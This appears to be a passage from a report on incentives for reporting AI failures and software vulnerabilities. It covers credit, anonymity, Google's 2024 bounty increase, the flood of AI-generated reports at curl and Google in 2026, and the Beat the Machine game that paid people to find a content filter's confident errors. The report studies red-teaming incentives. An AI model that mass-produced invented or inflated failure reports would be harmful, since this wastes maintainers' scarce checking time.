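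Competitors can't take away a badge as they can a leaderboard position, but people who know about an award can still be disappointed if they don't get it. The Edelweiss scheme had second and third levels for earlier winners. Gallus decided not to hand these out at random, because winners of the first award might have worked hard for the next one and missing it could have discouraged them. Recognition can also make people feel they have done enough. Gallus notes that this may happen when volunteers learn that they do more than average.

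A badge for a first accepted report avoids most of these problems. A second report earns nothing extra, so the badge gives people no reason to rush out dozens. Unlike a surprise award, it could also encourage someone who has never reported before. It would do little to keep that person reporting, and the project would still have to reject weak submissions from people who only wanted the badge.

### Who benefits from named credit

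Named credit, like a place on a leaderboard, can help a security researcher's career, and a student can list it in an application. Academics seem to care about these career benefits. The survey *Gaps between Open Science activities and actual recognition systems* asked researchers how they would like to be rewarded for open-science work, such as publishing their data. The most popular answer, at 54.5%, was for institutions to count the work in evaluations and career decisions. Only 14.3% wanted specific awards or bonuses. Reporting AI failures is a different activity, but if researchers feel similarly about it, named credit will motivate them more once universities and employers treat it as an achievement.

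Credit is harder to assign when many people contribute to a discovery. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, describe how Twitter users investigated the site's automatic photo cropping, which tended to keep white faces and cut out Black ones. After one person posted an example, others tried their own pictures. One user tested whether red and blue ties explained the result by swapping them in pictures of Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama, and found that they did not. Other people publicized the issue or collected the findings.

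A database that names only the first reporter leaves out anyone who ruled out a wrong explanation, even though that work helps developers find the right one. It also leaves out anyone who pulled the scattered evidence together, which Shen and colleagues found people struggled to do in all the cases they studied. Editors could list several contributors, or use a discretionary award to thank someone whose work does not fit the submission form.

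Shen and colleagues suggest offering reputation and points to users who report algorithmic bias. They also warn that rewards could make reporting less spontaneous or weaken people's own reasons for doing it, but they did not test either possibility. Twitter users investigated Twitter's image cropping without any promise of credit, so an organiser who added rewards in a case like this would be trying to improve reporting that already worked.

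### When a reporter cannot be named

Named credit is useless to people who need to hide that they reported a failure. An employee who reveals that the company's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice could lose their job. Someone who appears in a sexual deepfake may not want their name connected with it in a public database. A promise of confidentiality is likely to matter much more to these people than a badge.

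Few reporting systems offer full anonymity. In a comparison of 12 systems, Longpre and colleagues found that only three accepted anonymous reports: Anthropic's vulnerability form, the CERT Coordination Center and the AI Incident Database. The OpenAI, Google and 0DIN forms did not, although 0DIN will leave a researcher's name out of its published advisory. That protects the researcher from the public but not from a leak at 0DIN. An employee who reports a flaw to their own employer has even less protection, because the organisation they fear receives the report.

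Optional named credit can change the mix of reports even if it deters no one. Suppose a project receives 100 reports a month from researchers and 20 from employees. After it introduces optional credit, researchers send 150 and employees still send 20. Employees' share of the reports falls from 17% to 12%, so problems that only insiders can see become a smaller part of the record.

Pseudonyms offer a partial solution. The newcomers in Gallus's experiment used invented names, and only they knew who had won, so the award could not have helped their careers. It still kept more of them active. An AI reporting project could let people build a record under an invented name, which a student could later claim when applying for a job. An employee would have to be more careful, because a report can contain details that only a few colleagues know, and several reports under the same pseudonym make the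 author easier to identify.

Anonymity also makes triage harder. Longpre and colleagues expect that some recipients will need to ask for information that no single form can collect, which they can't do if the reporter left no contact details. The researchers' system, FLARE-AI, lets people write and download a report without identifying themselves or storing anything on its server. They can then decide who to send it to, and could answer questions from an email address created for the purpose.

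The "Anonymous" entry in the AI Incident Database's ranking shows that some people will report without personal credit, but readers can't tell from it whether one person found 50 incidents or 50 people found one each. Separate pseudonyms would let the editors recognise a reliable contributor without learning who they are.

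## Cash bounties

Badges and named credit cost little to give, but they do not pay for a reporter's time. A serious software flaw can take weeks or months to find, so companies that want outsiders to search for one often offer money. Nearly all the evidence on how people respond to bounties comes from the reporting of security vulnerabilities.

### From reward table to payment

A bounty programme begins with published rules. Laszka, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs*, read the rules of 111 programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other organisations. The rules listed the products researchers could test, the kinds of flaw that would earn nothing and the details a report should contain. Organisations often kept the final decision on payment for themselves.

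Some programmes also publish a reward table. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) reproduces Google's, which sets a maximum for each combination of attack and product. Someone who finds a way to run code on Google's servers can earn up to $101,010 if it affects the company's most sensitive products, but at most $5,000 for some low-priority ones. Reviewers pay less if the attack has practical limits and more if the report is very good.

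When a report arrives, a Google security engineer tries to reproduce the flaw and judge how much damage it could do, which can take a couple of weeks. If the flaw seems real, the engineer passes the report to the product team and a panel decides on payment, usually within another two or three weeks. The panel may conclude that the product works as intended or that the report is a duplicate. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* also exclude problems the company already knows about, so a researcher who finds a real flaw may not be paid.

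Smaller companies can pay a platform to check reports first. A HackerOne analyst explains in *The View from the Other Side* that the platform's triage team removes duplicate and irrelevant reports before passing the rest to the client. The client may then repeat some of the work. For example, GitLab's *HackerOne Process* tells the software company's engineers to review the platform's validation.

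If several people report the same flaw, usually only the first gets paid. A programme may raise its rewards as flaws become harder to find, so a researcher who waits could earn more but could also lose the whole reward to someone faster (*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow*, 2016).

With a cash bounty, the researcher bears the risk of a failed search, and the company has to check every report it receives. HackerOne published figures for the bounty programme it ran on its own systems in 2015. Nearly 600 people sent in about 1,500 reports, from which the company fixed 58 valid vulnerabilities and paid for 38. The average payout was $1,082, but only 41 people were paid, and the $41,100 total comes to about $27 per report submitted. Staff handled about 26 reports for every vulnerability they fixed.

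Published costs of bounty programmes often leave out the time staff spend sifting reports. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) discusses an estimate that an average programme costs $85,000 a year, but that figure excludes sifting time, platform subscriptions and programme management.

### What happened when Google raised its rewards

In July 2024, Google raised the top reward in its main vulnerability programme from $31,337 to $101,010. The effect of the increase was easier to isolate because Google had not substantially changed its rewards since 2013, and Wang and colleagues, who worked at Google, knew of no major changes at its main competitors around the same time.

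The researchers counted 957 different vulnerabilities, reported by 487 people between January 2023 and December 2024. They compared these with 367 vulnerabilities from two other Google programmes, for product abuse and open-source software, whose reward tables stayed the same. They left out anything found through special grants or in-person events. Several of these events took place after the increase and drew top security researchers away from ordinary reporting, so the exclusion probably made the effect look smaller.

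| | Bugs a month, before | Bugs a month, after | Average payment, before | Average payment, after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs, raised rewards | 35.38 | 48.33 | $1,507 | $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| All bugs, unchanged rewards | 14.88 | 16.50 | $1,783 | $3,142 | 0.14 (−0.70 to 1.80) |
| Top-tier bugs, raised rewards | 0.33 | 3.33 | $7,417 | $16,626 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |
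| High-merit bugs, raised rewards | 1.50 | 5.66 | $5,064 | $11,567 | 2.16 (0.70 to 9.00) |

Elasticity is the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the payment, so a value below 1 means the number of bugs grew more slowly than the payment. High-merit bugs, which came from reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptional, rose from 1.50 to 5.66 a month, an increase of 278%. The average payment for them rose by 128%. The elasticity was 2.16, meaning the number of bugs grew about twice as fast as the payment.

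These elasticities are imprecise because valuable bugs are rare. Another version of the paper reports later high-merit figures of 4.67 bugs a month and $13,017, which gives an elasticity of 1.34. The difference between 5.66 and 4.67 bugs a month is only about six bugs over six months.

Top-tier bugs affect Google's most sensitive products or have global impact. They became ten times as common, but had started at only about one every three months. The July table also had new product categories, so a change in how reviewers sorted bugs could explain some of the increase. The high-merit result also shows an increase and does not depend on those categories. For bugs that reviewers rated high or critical in severity, the elasticity was only 0.26 in one version and 0.24 in the other.

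The evidence that Google received more bugs overall is weaker. The monthly average rose by 12.94, or 37%, and a simple comparison of the two periods suggests that the rise is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). Wang and colleagues also used a regression discontinuity design, which fits one line to the months before the bounty increase and another to the months after it, then measures the gap between them in July 2024. The gap was 13.06 bugs, but the 95% interval ran from −2.51 to 28.63, so it could have been zero. This test is designed to detect a sudden jump, and it could miss a delayed rise if researchers who started work in July found nothing until the autumn. For top-tier bugs, the same test showed a clear jump of about two a month.

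In October 2024, Google also launched a separate programme for its Cloud products, with similar rewards. Wang and colleagues combined the two programmes in their main analysis, so publicity for the launch may have contributed to the rise. When they removed all Cloud bugs, the overall increase disappeared, but top-tier and high-merit bugs still became more common. The increase in valuable bugs is therefore much better supported than the increase in the total.

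The average payment is also an imperfect measure of what Google offered. In the two comparison programmes, the average rose by 76% even though the reward tables had not changed, presumably because the mix of rewarded bugs was different. Some of the rise in the main programme probably had the same cause.

Multiplying the monthly bug counts by the average payments suggests that Google's spending on ordinary rewards rose from about $53,000 to $202,000 a month. Each additional bug was expensive, at roughly $11,500, because Google also had to pay the higher rates for flaws that people would have reported anyway. The mix of bugs also became more valuable, so this figure overstates what Google paid for quantity alone.

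### Who responded to the higher rewards

Wang and colleagues separated veterans, who had submitted something before rewards increased, from people who first submitted afterwards. Veterans found fewer bugs overall after the increase, which is normal as people lose interest or run out of ideas. But they found more top-tier and high-merit bugs, so the higher rewards seem to have redirected their effort.

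The share of bugs in ordinary Google products fell from roughly 29% to 14%, even though Google had raised many of the rewards for them too. The mix of reports may therefore reflect the rewards as much as the flaws in Google's products.

Newcomers found a larger share of bugs than in earlier six-month periods, but the number of first-time submitters did not rise significantly. The number who went on to find at least one bug grew slightly. Most of the difference came from a small group of unusually productive newcomers, almost none of whom had moved from Google's other programmes. Raising the reward therefore attracted a few more experts but not many more beginners, at least in the first six months.

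### The reports missing from the Google study

The study counts only distinct bugs that Google's staff have confirmed. Most reports do not lead to any bug, and the vast majority of newcomers never find one. These data are not enough to calculate whether the share of valid reports rose or fell, or how much extra work the increase created.

If half of the additional reports were valid, Google's engineers would have had to check 26 more reports a month to find the 13 additional bugs. If the reports were as weak as those HackerOne received in 2015, the engineers would have had to check about 335 more a month. Wang and colleagues would have published the same result in either case. The steady number of newcomers is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show how many reports each person sent.

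Invalid reports can grow much faster than participation. Sridhar and Ng note that HackerOne's public programmes attracted about 3.5 times as many people as its invitation-only ones, but received roughly ten times as many invalid reports.

The Google results also come from a period when fewer people used AI to find bugs. The number of newcomers grew in 2025, which Wang and colleagues think could be a delayed response to the rewards or an effect of AI tools. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) describes new criteria for two other Google programmes, Android and Chrome, that favour quality and real-world impact over volume. SecurityWeek reports that some individual payments may fall, although Google expects its total spending in 2026 to exceed the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025. If AI reduces the effort of finding bugs, the same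 reward could now attract far more reports than it did in 2024.

### Older evidence on money and other motives

The earlier estimates also suggest that money has a modest effect on the total number of valid reports. Sridhar and Ng used HackerOne's private records of more than 50,000 valid reports from August 2014 to January 2020. They estimated an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 for a typical programme, close to Google's overall figure of 0.21.

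Their model relates the number of valid reports each month to the logarithm of the bounty, with a coefficient of 0.79. The median programme received four valid reports a month, so its elasticity, the coefficient divided by the number of reports, was about 0.2. Doubling the bounty would bring such a programme roughly one extra report every two months.

Sridhar and Ng could not control for the severity of the bugs, so they think they probably underestimated the response to price. HackerOne's programme managers told them that beginners paid little attention to price because they wanted experience and exposure, while the best researchers, who had more choice, responded to it more. This fits the later Google result, in which reports of valuable bugs increased most.

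Sridhar and Ng summarise an earlier analysis of HackerOne and the Chinese platform Wooyun that found programmes offering more money received more reports. This correlation is hard to interpret because programmes that pay well may also have larger products or better-known names.

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) compared the bounty programs of two web browsers, Chrome and Firefox. Over three years, Chrome spent about $580,000 on 501 bounties and Firefox about $570,000 on 190. Chrome usually paid small amounts but offered a chance of a very large one, while Firefox paid a fixed sum. The chance of a large prize may have helped Chrome attract more reports, but the browsers also differed in other ways, including their architecture and the number of critical flaws, so the comparison can't show which payment system works better.

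In *Bug Hunters’ Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 159 bounty hunters to rate the benefits of the work, then converted the ratings into scores. The highest-scoring benefits were money (0.191), learning (0.170), enjoyment (0.140) and protection from legal action (0.118). Altruism (0.062) and reputation (0.048) scored much lower.

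Dividing one benefit's score by the sum of two benefits' scores gives the estimated chance that a hunter would rate the first above the second. The chance is 53% for money over learning, or 0.191 ÷ (0.191 + 0.170), and 80% for money over reputation. Leaderboards may therefore matter less to these hunters than their prominence on bounty sites suggests, though the survey measured what hunters said rather than what they did.

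Legal protection can matter more than a larger reward, which would not remove a researcher's fear of being sued. Sridhar and Ng cite a survey of 1,698 of HackerOne's top researchers in which nearly a quarter had kept a vulnerability to themselves because they feared legal liability and the company had no disclosure policy. A clear promise from the company not to sue might remove that fear.

### Professional and incidental reporters

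A professional reporter deliberately searches for failures, often for income or to build a career. An incidental reporter comes across one while using a product or because an AI system has harmed them. The terms describe how people find failures, not how skilled they are. A doctor who happens to notice that a chatbot has recommended a dangerous dose is an incidental reporter, but may understand the failure better than a bounty hunter would.

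Bounty programmes mainly attract professional reporters, though many find very little. Finifter and colleagues found that most people who received a reward from Chrome or Firefox received only one. They may have found a flaw by chance or searched for months without finding a second. Sridhar and Ng cite figures showing that the top 7% of hackers made nearly 40% of valid submissions.

A cash bounty can lead a professional to search for longer or examine a different product. An incidental reporter has already found the failure, so a bounty can only make them more likely to report it. Suppose 300 people notice in a month that a chatbot has given them wrong advice, and 6 report it. A bounty could raise the number of honest reports to 300 at most, and many might describe the same failure.

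The payment needed might be small, because describing a conversation takes minutes, while finding a software vulnerability can take months. But people could invent conversations just as quickly to collect the bounty. Someone who claims to have broken into a server has to provide steps that an engineer can follow to check the claim. Repeating a reported conversation is a less reliable check, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently the next time. The developer would often have to search its own logs to tell an honest report from an invented one, and an outside database could not search those logs.

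The elasticities from Google and HackerOne are therefore a better guide to specialist channels such as 0DIN than to how patients, loan applicants or ordinary chatbot users would respond to a bounty.

### Whether cash could put volunteers off

Payment can weaken a person's own reasons for doing something, an effect called motivation crowding. Suppose a volunteer considers the effort of writing a report equivalent to losing $20 and the satisfaction of warning others equivalent to gaining $30. They will report the failure without payment. If a $5 payment makes the task feel like badly paid work and cuts the satisfaction to $10, the total benefit is $15, which is less than the $20 of effort, so they stop reporting. A $25 payment would be enough for them to start again, but the organiser would be paying for reports it used to get free.

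In this example, a small payment is worse than none. If the payment didn't change the volunteer's satisfaction, even $5 would make reporting more attractive. Whether a payment crowds out voluntary reporting therefore depends on how people understand it as well as on its size.

The bounty studies can't show whether cash crowds out voluntary reporting. Sridhar and Ng included only programmes that already paid cash, and Google had been paying for years before July 2024. Crowding out would be easiest to detect when a project that had relied on volunteers introduced its first small payment. The number of valid bugs rose with the payments, though more slowly, so the low elasticities are not evidence of crowding out.

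Payment probably displaces less altruism in professional bounty hunters, since they rate money highest and altruism low. But when Akgul and colleagues interviewed 24 hunters, eight said something else mattered more to them than money. One reported bugs regardless of payment, saying, "I just want to make companies secure." Another sometimes looked for unpaid programmes because vulnerabilities were easier to find there. Laszka and colleagues found that about half of the HackerOne programmes they studied paid no money, so unpaid reporting can exist alongside a cash market.

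Cash bounties could more plausibly crowd out personal motivation among people who contribute to incident databases, though this is untested. If the AI Incident Database started paying $5 a report, an editor who joined to help others learn from past harms might begin to wonder whether the work was worth the money. They might also resent newcomers who earned more by filing quick reports.

Bounties may affect victims differently from other reporters. Someone whose face appears in a sexual deepfake may want the image removed, and someone wrongly refused a loan may want the decision reversed. A small bounty does neither and could seem insulting given the harm. Other victims might welcome it as payment for the time they spent collecting screenshots and answering questions, so the effect could differ even between two people harmed by the same system.

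Cash could also make victims less credible, because the developer they accused could point out that they had been paid for the report. A project that wanted to help victims with their costs could reduce this problem by paying them for time spent answering follow-up questions, whether or not it accepted their reports. The payment would not depend on how serious the harm sounded.

A project could test for crowding before committing to a bounty. It could randomly offer some previous volunteers a small payment for their next report, invite others to contribute as usual, and compare how many valid reports each group sent. It would need to keep counting after the payments stopped, because volunteers used to being paid might not go back to reporting for free.

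## Machine-written reports and the cost of checking

When Google raised its bounties in 2024, writing a believable vulnerability report still took some skill. A language model can now write one in seconds, whether or not the vulnerability exists. Someone still has to check each report, and in 2026 several bounty programmes closed, paused or changed their terms.

### When a weak report is worth sending

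Someone who only wants the money has a reason to submit a report whenever

p × R > c

Writing a report is profitable on average when the reward multiplied by the chance that the programme accepts the report exceeds the cost of writing it. If a report takes $50 worth of time and the reward is $500, the writer needs a better than 10% chance of acceptance. If a language model cuts the cost to $0.50, the writer needs only a better than 0.1% chance. Someone who is right once in 500 attempts would lose $24,500 for every accepted report at the old cost, but make $250 at the new one.

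Only the ratio of cost to reward matters here, so making reports 100 times cheaper encourages weak ones as much as raising the reward from $500 to $50,000. Cutting the reward to $50 would be a poor remedy, because the $0.50 report would still need only a 1% chance of earning it to break even, while an expert who spends weeks on each search would have little reason to start.

Rewards that rise with severity also encourage exaggeration, because calling a flaw serious takes no more effort than calling it minor. Daniel Stenberg is the founder and lead developer of curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet. He reports in *curl bug-bounty stats* that curl's bounty paid roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one. He writes that it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem.

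### What each valid report costs to check

The checking time for each valid report is the time per check divided by precision, the share of reports that are valid. If a check takes 30 minutes and precision is 20%, staff check five reports on average to find a valid one, which takes 2.5 hours. At 5% precision they check 20, which takes 10 hours.

Half an hour is too low an estimate for software. The website CoClaw, citing a post by Stenberg, reports that each submission to curl typically occupied three or four of its seven security team members for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. If 5% of reports were genuine, the team would spend 30 to 240 hours checking reports for each genuine vulnerability.

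A separate fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, paid the rewards and gave curl an extra 20% each time, so the project earned money from every valid report. Its maintainers still closed the bounty because of the time and strain of dealing with invalid ones.

### What happened when curl stopped paying

The bounty ran from April 2019 to January 31, 2026. When Stenberg announced its end, he wrote that it had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. The table combines figures from several of his posts.

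| Period | Bounty | Reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier years | Yes | About 6 a month | 15.4% (73 of 477) |
| First half of 2025 | Yes | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| March and April 2026 | No | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| May 2026 | No | More than 1 a day | Not stated |

Obvious machine-written junk, which maintainers call "slop", explains only part of the fall in the confirmed share in 2025. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, estimated that slop made up about 20% of submissions. Without it, the confirmed share would have been about 6%, still far below the earlier 15%. He suspected that AI had misled many of the other reporters too, and that they had hidden their use of it better. He also thought researchers might already have found the easiest flaws.

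Before ending the bounty, Stenberg required reporters to declare whether they had used AI. The Linux news site LWN reports that this worked for three or four reports, after which people stopped admitting that they had. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little.

Stenberg hoped that ending the payments would remove the incentive to send invented reports. Fewer reports arrived in February, though some slop had already reached the new inbox. But curl had moved its reporting form from HackerOne to GitHub when it ended the payments. In the February 12, 2026 issue of his newsletter, *Daniel's week*, Stenberg wrote that it was too early to tell whether the drop would last or whether the move had caused it.

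On March 1, curl returned to HackerOne, still without a reward. Reports then rose to about double the 2025 rate, and their quality recovered, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026). Reporters seem to have known that they would not be paid, since none had questioned the lack of a reward as of *Daniel's week* of March 13, 2026. The record number of reports without a reward suggests that cash was not the main attraction.

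The recovery in report quality is weak evidence that the bounty had been attracting bad reports. When someone asked on social media why reports had improved in March, Stenberg replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him in an informal poll that they had seen the same trend. Firefox still had a bounty, so its improvement cannot have come from ending one.

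The bounty can't fully explain the flood of reports to curl in 2025. HackerOne's figures showed curl's reports rising sharply while those of other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, stayed mostly flat or fell slightly. Stenberg still suspects that money was a large part of the explanation, but curl's fame may also have made it an obvious target.

The case is therefore weak evidence of how removing a reward affects precision. It is better evidence that reports keep coming without cash rewards once they take little effort to produce. In the entry condition, R can include anything the reporter values, such as named credit in a security advisory, publicity for a new scanning tool, or a CVE, the public identifier given to a recognised vulnerability. After curl fixed one reporter's bug without granting a CVE, the reporter took the dispute to MITRE, which rejected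 the request in June 2026, more than four months after it first contacted curl. The reporter had submitted the original report before the bounty closed, so money may also have been a motive.

### Better reports and a heavier workload

Higher precision reduced the checking time per valid report, but the team had more checking to do overall because it received more reports. If each check takes 30 minutes, two reports a week with 5% precision take one hour a week, or 10 hours per valid report. Seven reports a week with 15% precision take 3.5 hours a week, or about 3.3 hours per valid report.

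Valid reports also create work after the check. Stenberg has to write a patch, find out when the flaw first appeared, draft an advisory and discuss it all with the reporter. In May 2026, he wrote that this took up almost all his days and that his wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time.

The project then refused all vulnerability reports during July. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) described the break as possibly the project's best decision in a long while, because the maintainers could rest and return to work they had neglected. He expected a rush when the form reopened on August 3. The first report arrived within 30 minutes, but *Daniel's week* of August 8, 2026 counted only seven that week, one of them a confirmed vulnerability. Closing the form evidently did not just postpone a month's reports, although users had to wait longer for fixes to any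 flaws researchers would have reported in July.

The relief was temporary. In October, curl released fixes for 22 vulnerabilities at once, and on October 26 it began requiring people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. More than 90% of recent submissions had been below high severity. Stenberg accepts that public reports give attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw and that each report takes as much work as before, but he hopes more people will share the work.

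### Google's halt and other changes in 2026

Google's open-source bounty programme, one of the two comparison programmes in Wang and colleagues' study, covers software that the company gives away, such as the programming language Go. By March 2026, the programme was receiving what Google called a "massive surge in AI-generated reports" (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Some reports contained made-up explanations of how an attacker could trigger a flaw. Others described real coding mistakes in parts of a program that never run, where they could do little harm.

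Google responded by dropping some of the lower rewards and asking for stronger proof in certain categories. A reporter might have to reproduce the flaw in OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service, or get a fix accepted into the software. CSO's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) describes this as a refusal to accept AI-generated submissions, but in the passage it quotes, Google asks only for better proof.

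Despite these rules, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the programme on October 1. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, quotes the company's explanation that automated submissions had risen significantly, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Without monthly submission counts, outsiders can't tell whether the March rules slowed the rise.

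Google still accepts reports about its supply chain, meaning ways to tamper with software before it reaches users, according to TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026). A 2025 copy of Google's *OSS VRP* page lists rewards of up to $31,337 for a supply-chain flaw in a flagship project, but at most $7,500 for a product vulnerability. Under the entry condition, the higher reward should attract more weak reports. Google may still accept them because believable supply-chain claims are harder to generate, or because it considers the real ones too important to miss.

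Other programmes had similar trouble. Submissions to Bugcrowd, which runs bounties for other companies, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March 2026, and most were false or low-quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, paused its bounty in April.

The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid curl's reporters and awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, stopped accepting submissions for a different reason. Briefly's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts* quotes the fund's explanation that AI-assisted research had changed the balance between the flaws people find and the capacity to fix them. Stricter checking would not solve that problem, because the backlog of repairs comes from valid reports.

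Some organisations changed their bounty terms instead of closing their programmes. Google's new rules for Chrome and Android favour short reports containing little more than a reproducer (a file or set of steps that triggers the flaw), according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. A long explanation used to be some evidence of effort, but a language model can now produce one with little effort from the sender. A reproducer lets the engineer test the claim directly, which shortens the check even if the share of valid reports stays the same. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) reserves Firefox's highest reward for attacks that fully escape the browser's protective sandbox, though AI reports may not have been the reason.

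More money for checking could also help. Google, Anthropic, Amazon's AWS, Microsoft and OpenAI are contributing to a $12.5 million fund that will give open-source maintainers AI tools for sorting reports. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel developer, welcomed the help but warned that grants alone would not solve the problem.

### The real flaws that AI tools find

A program that refused every report written with AI would now miss many genuine vulnerabilities. Keverenge reports that PageBreak, one of Google's own AI agents, found more than 500 flaws in the company's web applications that could let an attacker run scripts in a visitor's browser. At curl, AI scanning tools led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in less than a year. Later in 2026, Stenberg wrote that slop had practically disappeared since the spring and that all of the hundreds of vulnerability reports in recent months had involved AI.

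One of these reports described one of curl's worst flaws in years. In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used the company's OSS Scanner to find that a malicious server could run code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it. An attack would have been very difficult in practice, but curl rated the flaw high severity and brought forward its next release. By late 2026, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, almost as many as its bounty had produced in nearly seven years. Much of that increase must come from better tools, since the bounty was open only in January that year.

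AI tools remain poor at judging which flaws matter. In May, a scan of curl with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but the curl team spent several hours checking them and agreed with only one. In November, OSS Scanner sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
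| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Only 11% of the reports identified a vulnerability, but 91% identified either a vulnerability or an ordinary bug. Most therefore described a real bug but were wrong to call it a vulnerability. The 11% figure was low partly because curl had raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability, so it is not directly comparable with the 15–16% from spring. Stenberg also noted that AI tends to find bugs no user has ever run into.

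Fixing a problem can take longer than confirming that it is real. Eleven of the 41 real problems were still waiting for a fix when Stenberg wrote about them. Some came with a patch that was almost right, but in most cases someone had to read a very long report and write the fix. Google is trying to reduce this work with an AI agent that investigates the cause of each flaw OSS-Fuzz finds and sends maintainers a patch with the report, according to its *From finding to fixing reducing maintainer burden with automated patches*. Maintainers still have to decide whether to accept the patch.

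### What this means for reports of AI failures

A plausible account of a chatbot giving dangerous advice is as easy to generate as a vulnerability report, and often harder to verify because the chatbot may not repeat the failure. If a failure occurs in one of every 20 attempts, a checker who tries 20 times has a 36% chance of never seeing it, and would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A program can submit the question 59 times, but if the failure is bad medical advice, someone with medical knowledge may have to read every answer. Even 59 good answers would not prove that the report was invented, because the failure might be rarer than the checker assumed or the developer might have updated the model.

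Editors of databases built from press reports cannot rerun an event to check it. They can quickly reject a submission that links to an article that does not exist, but they need longer to reject one that links to a real web page containing an invented story, especially if other sites have copied it. These databases do not pay for reports, but the curl case suggests that this offers limited protection once reports take almost no effort to write. A place on the leaderboard or a link to the submitter's own website might be enough reason to submit them.

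True but trivial reports could be a bigger burden than invented ones, as they have become at curl. Someone could set an AI agent to search thousands of local news sites and submit every story in which an AI system made a mistake. If the agent sent 20 stories a day and each took 30 minutes to check, an editor would need 10 hours a day to keep up. The agent could also find the reports in other languages that Atherton has asked for. Whether it helped would depend on how well its user selected stories before submitting them.

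Language models can do some of the checking too, as they already do for the OECD monitor. They make it less work to decide whether an article is relevant, but not necessarily whether it is accurate or up to date. The monitor lists the flood of fake bug reports as an AI incident. Its entry, *AI-Generated Fake Reports Disrupt Bug Bounty Programs* (OECD, 2026), has a summary marked as AI-generated that includes curl among the affected companies, although no company owns curl. The entry is dated May 15 and describes the flood as continuing, but Stenberg had written more than three weeks earlier that slop was no longer a problem for the project.

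## Contests that pay for AI failures

Contest organisers set the target and scoring rule in advance, so the effect of a particular rule on what people look for is easier to see than in an open-ended bounty programme. Some organisers had to rewrite their rules as soon as they saw the first entries.

### Paying people to find confident mistakes

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) described a game that paid people to find web pages that an automatic filter had misclassified. Advertisers use such filters to keep their adverts away from hate speech and adult content.

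Hate speech makes up less than 0.1% of web pages, so ordinary spot checks rarely find the worst errors. If a filter correctly classifies 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones, someone who checks pages at random has to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that the filter let through. Along the way they will find about 1,000 harmless pages that it blocked.

The researchers recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. A player earned 1 cent for every five pages submitted and up to 50 cents for each page the filter got wrong. Separate judges decided what each page contained.

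In the first version, players waited between a few minutes and a few hours for a judge, so they couldn't tell whether they were doing well. The second version immediately showed them how the filter had labeled each page. Players then looked for harmless pages that the filter had labeled hateful, because those were easy to find, while the researchers wanted hateful pages that it had labeled harmless. Some players also cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the filter had mislabeled them.

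Attenberg and colleagues responded by setting a separate task for each kind of error, so the system could immediately reject errors of the wrong kind. They also tied the payment to the filter's confidence. A player earned the full 50 cents for an error the filter had made with near-total confidence, but less for one made with 75% confidence. Players even earned a small bonus for pages the filter had judged correctly but with low confidence, such as 60%.

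The researchers tested the game by comparing it with a standard check, in which people inspected a random sample of pages drawn evenly from every level of the filter's confidence.

| Type of page | Errors in the random sample | Errors among players' submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | over 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

About a quarter of the errors that players found were serious ones, in which the filter had classified an offensive page as harmless with 100% confidence. Most of the errors in the random sample were near misses.

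Players could see the filter's verdict before they submitted a page, yet 73% of the hate-speech submissions contained no error. Players may have submitted some of these to earn the small bonus for uncertain pages, but the published percentages don't separate those from false claims of error.

Attenberg and colleagues then trained a new model on the errors players had found. It learned to sort them fairly well, so the errors seem to have followed patterns. But it did badly on the errors from the random sample, and a model trained on that sample did badly on the errors players had found. A company using only the game would therefore have got a poor picture of its filter's everyday mistakes, while one using only random sampling would have missed many of the worst.

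### Points and prizes at DEF CON in 2023

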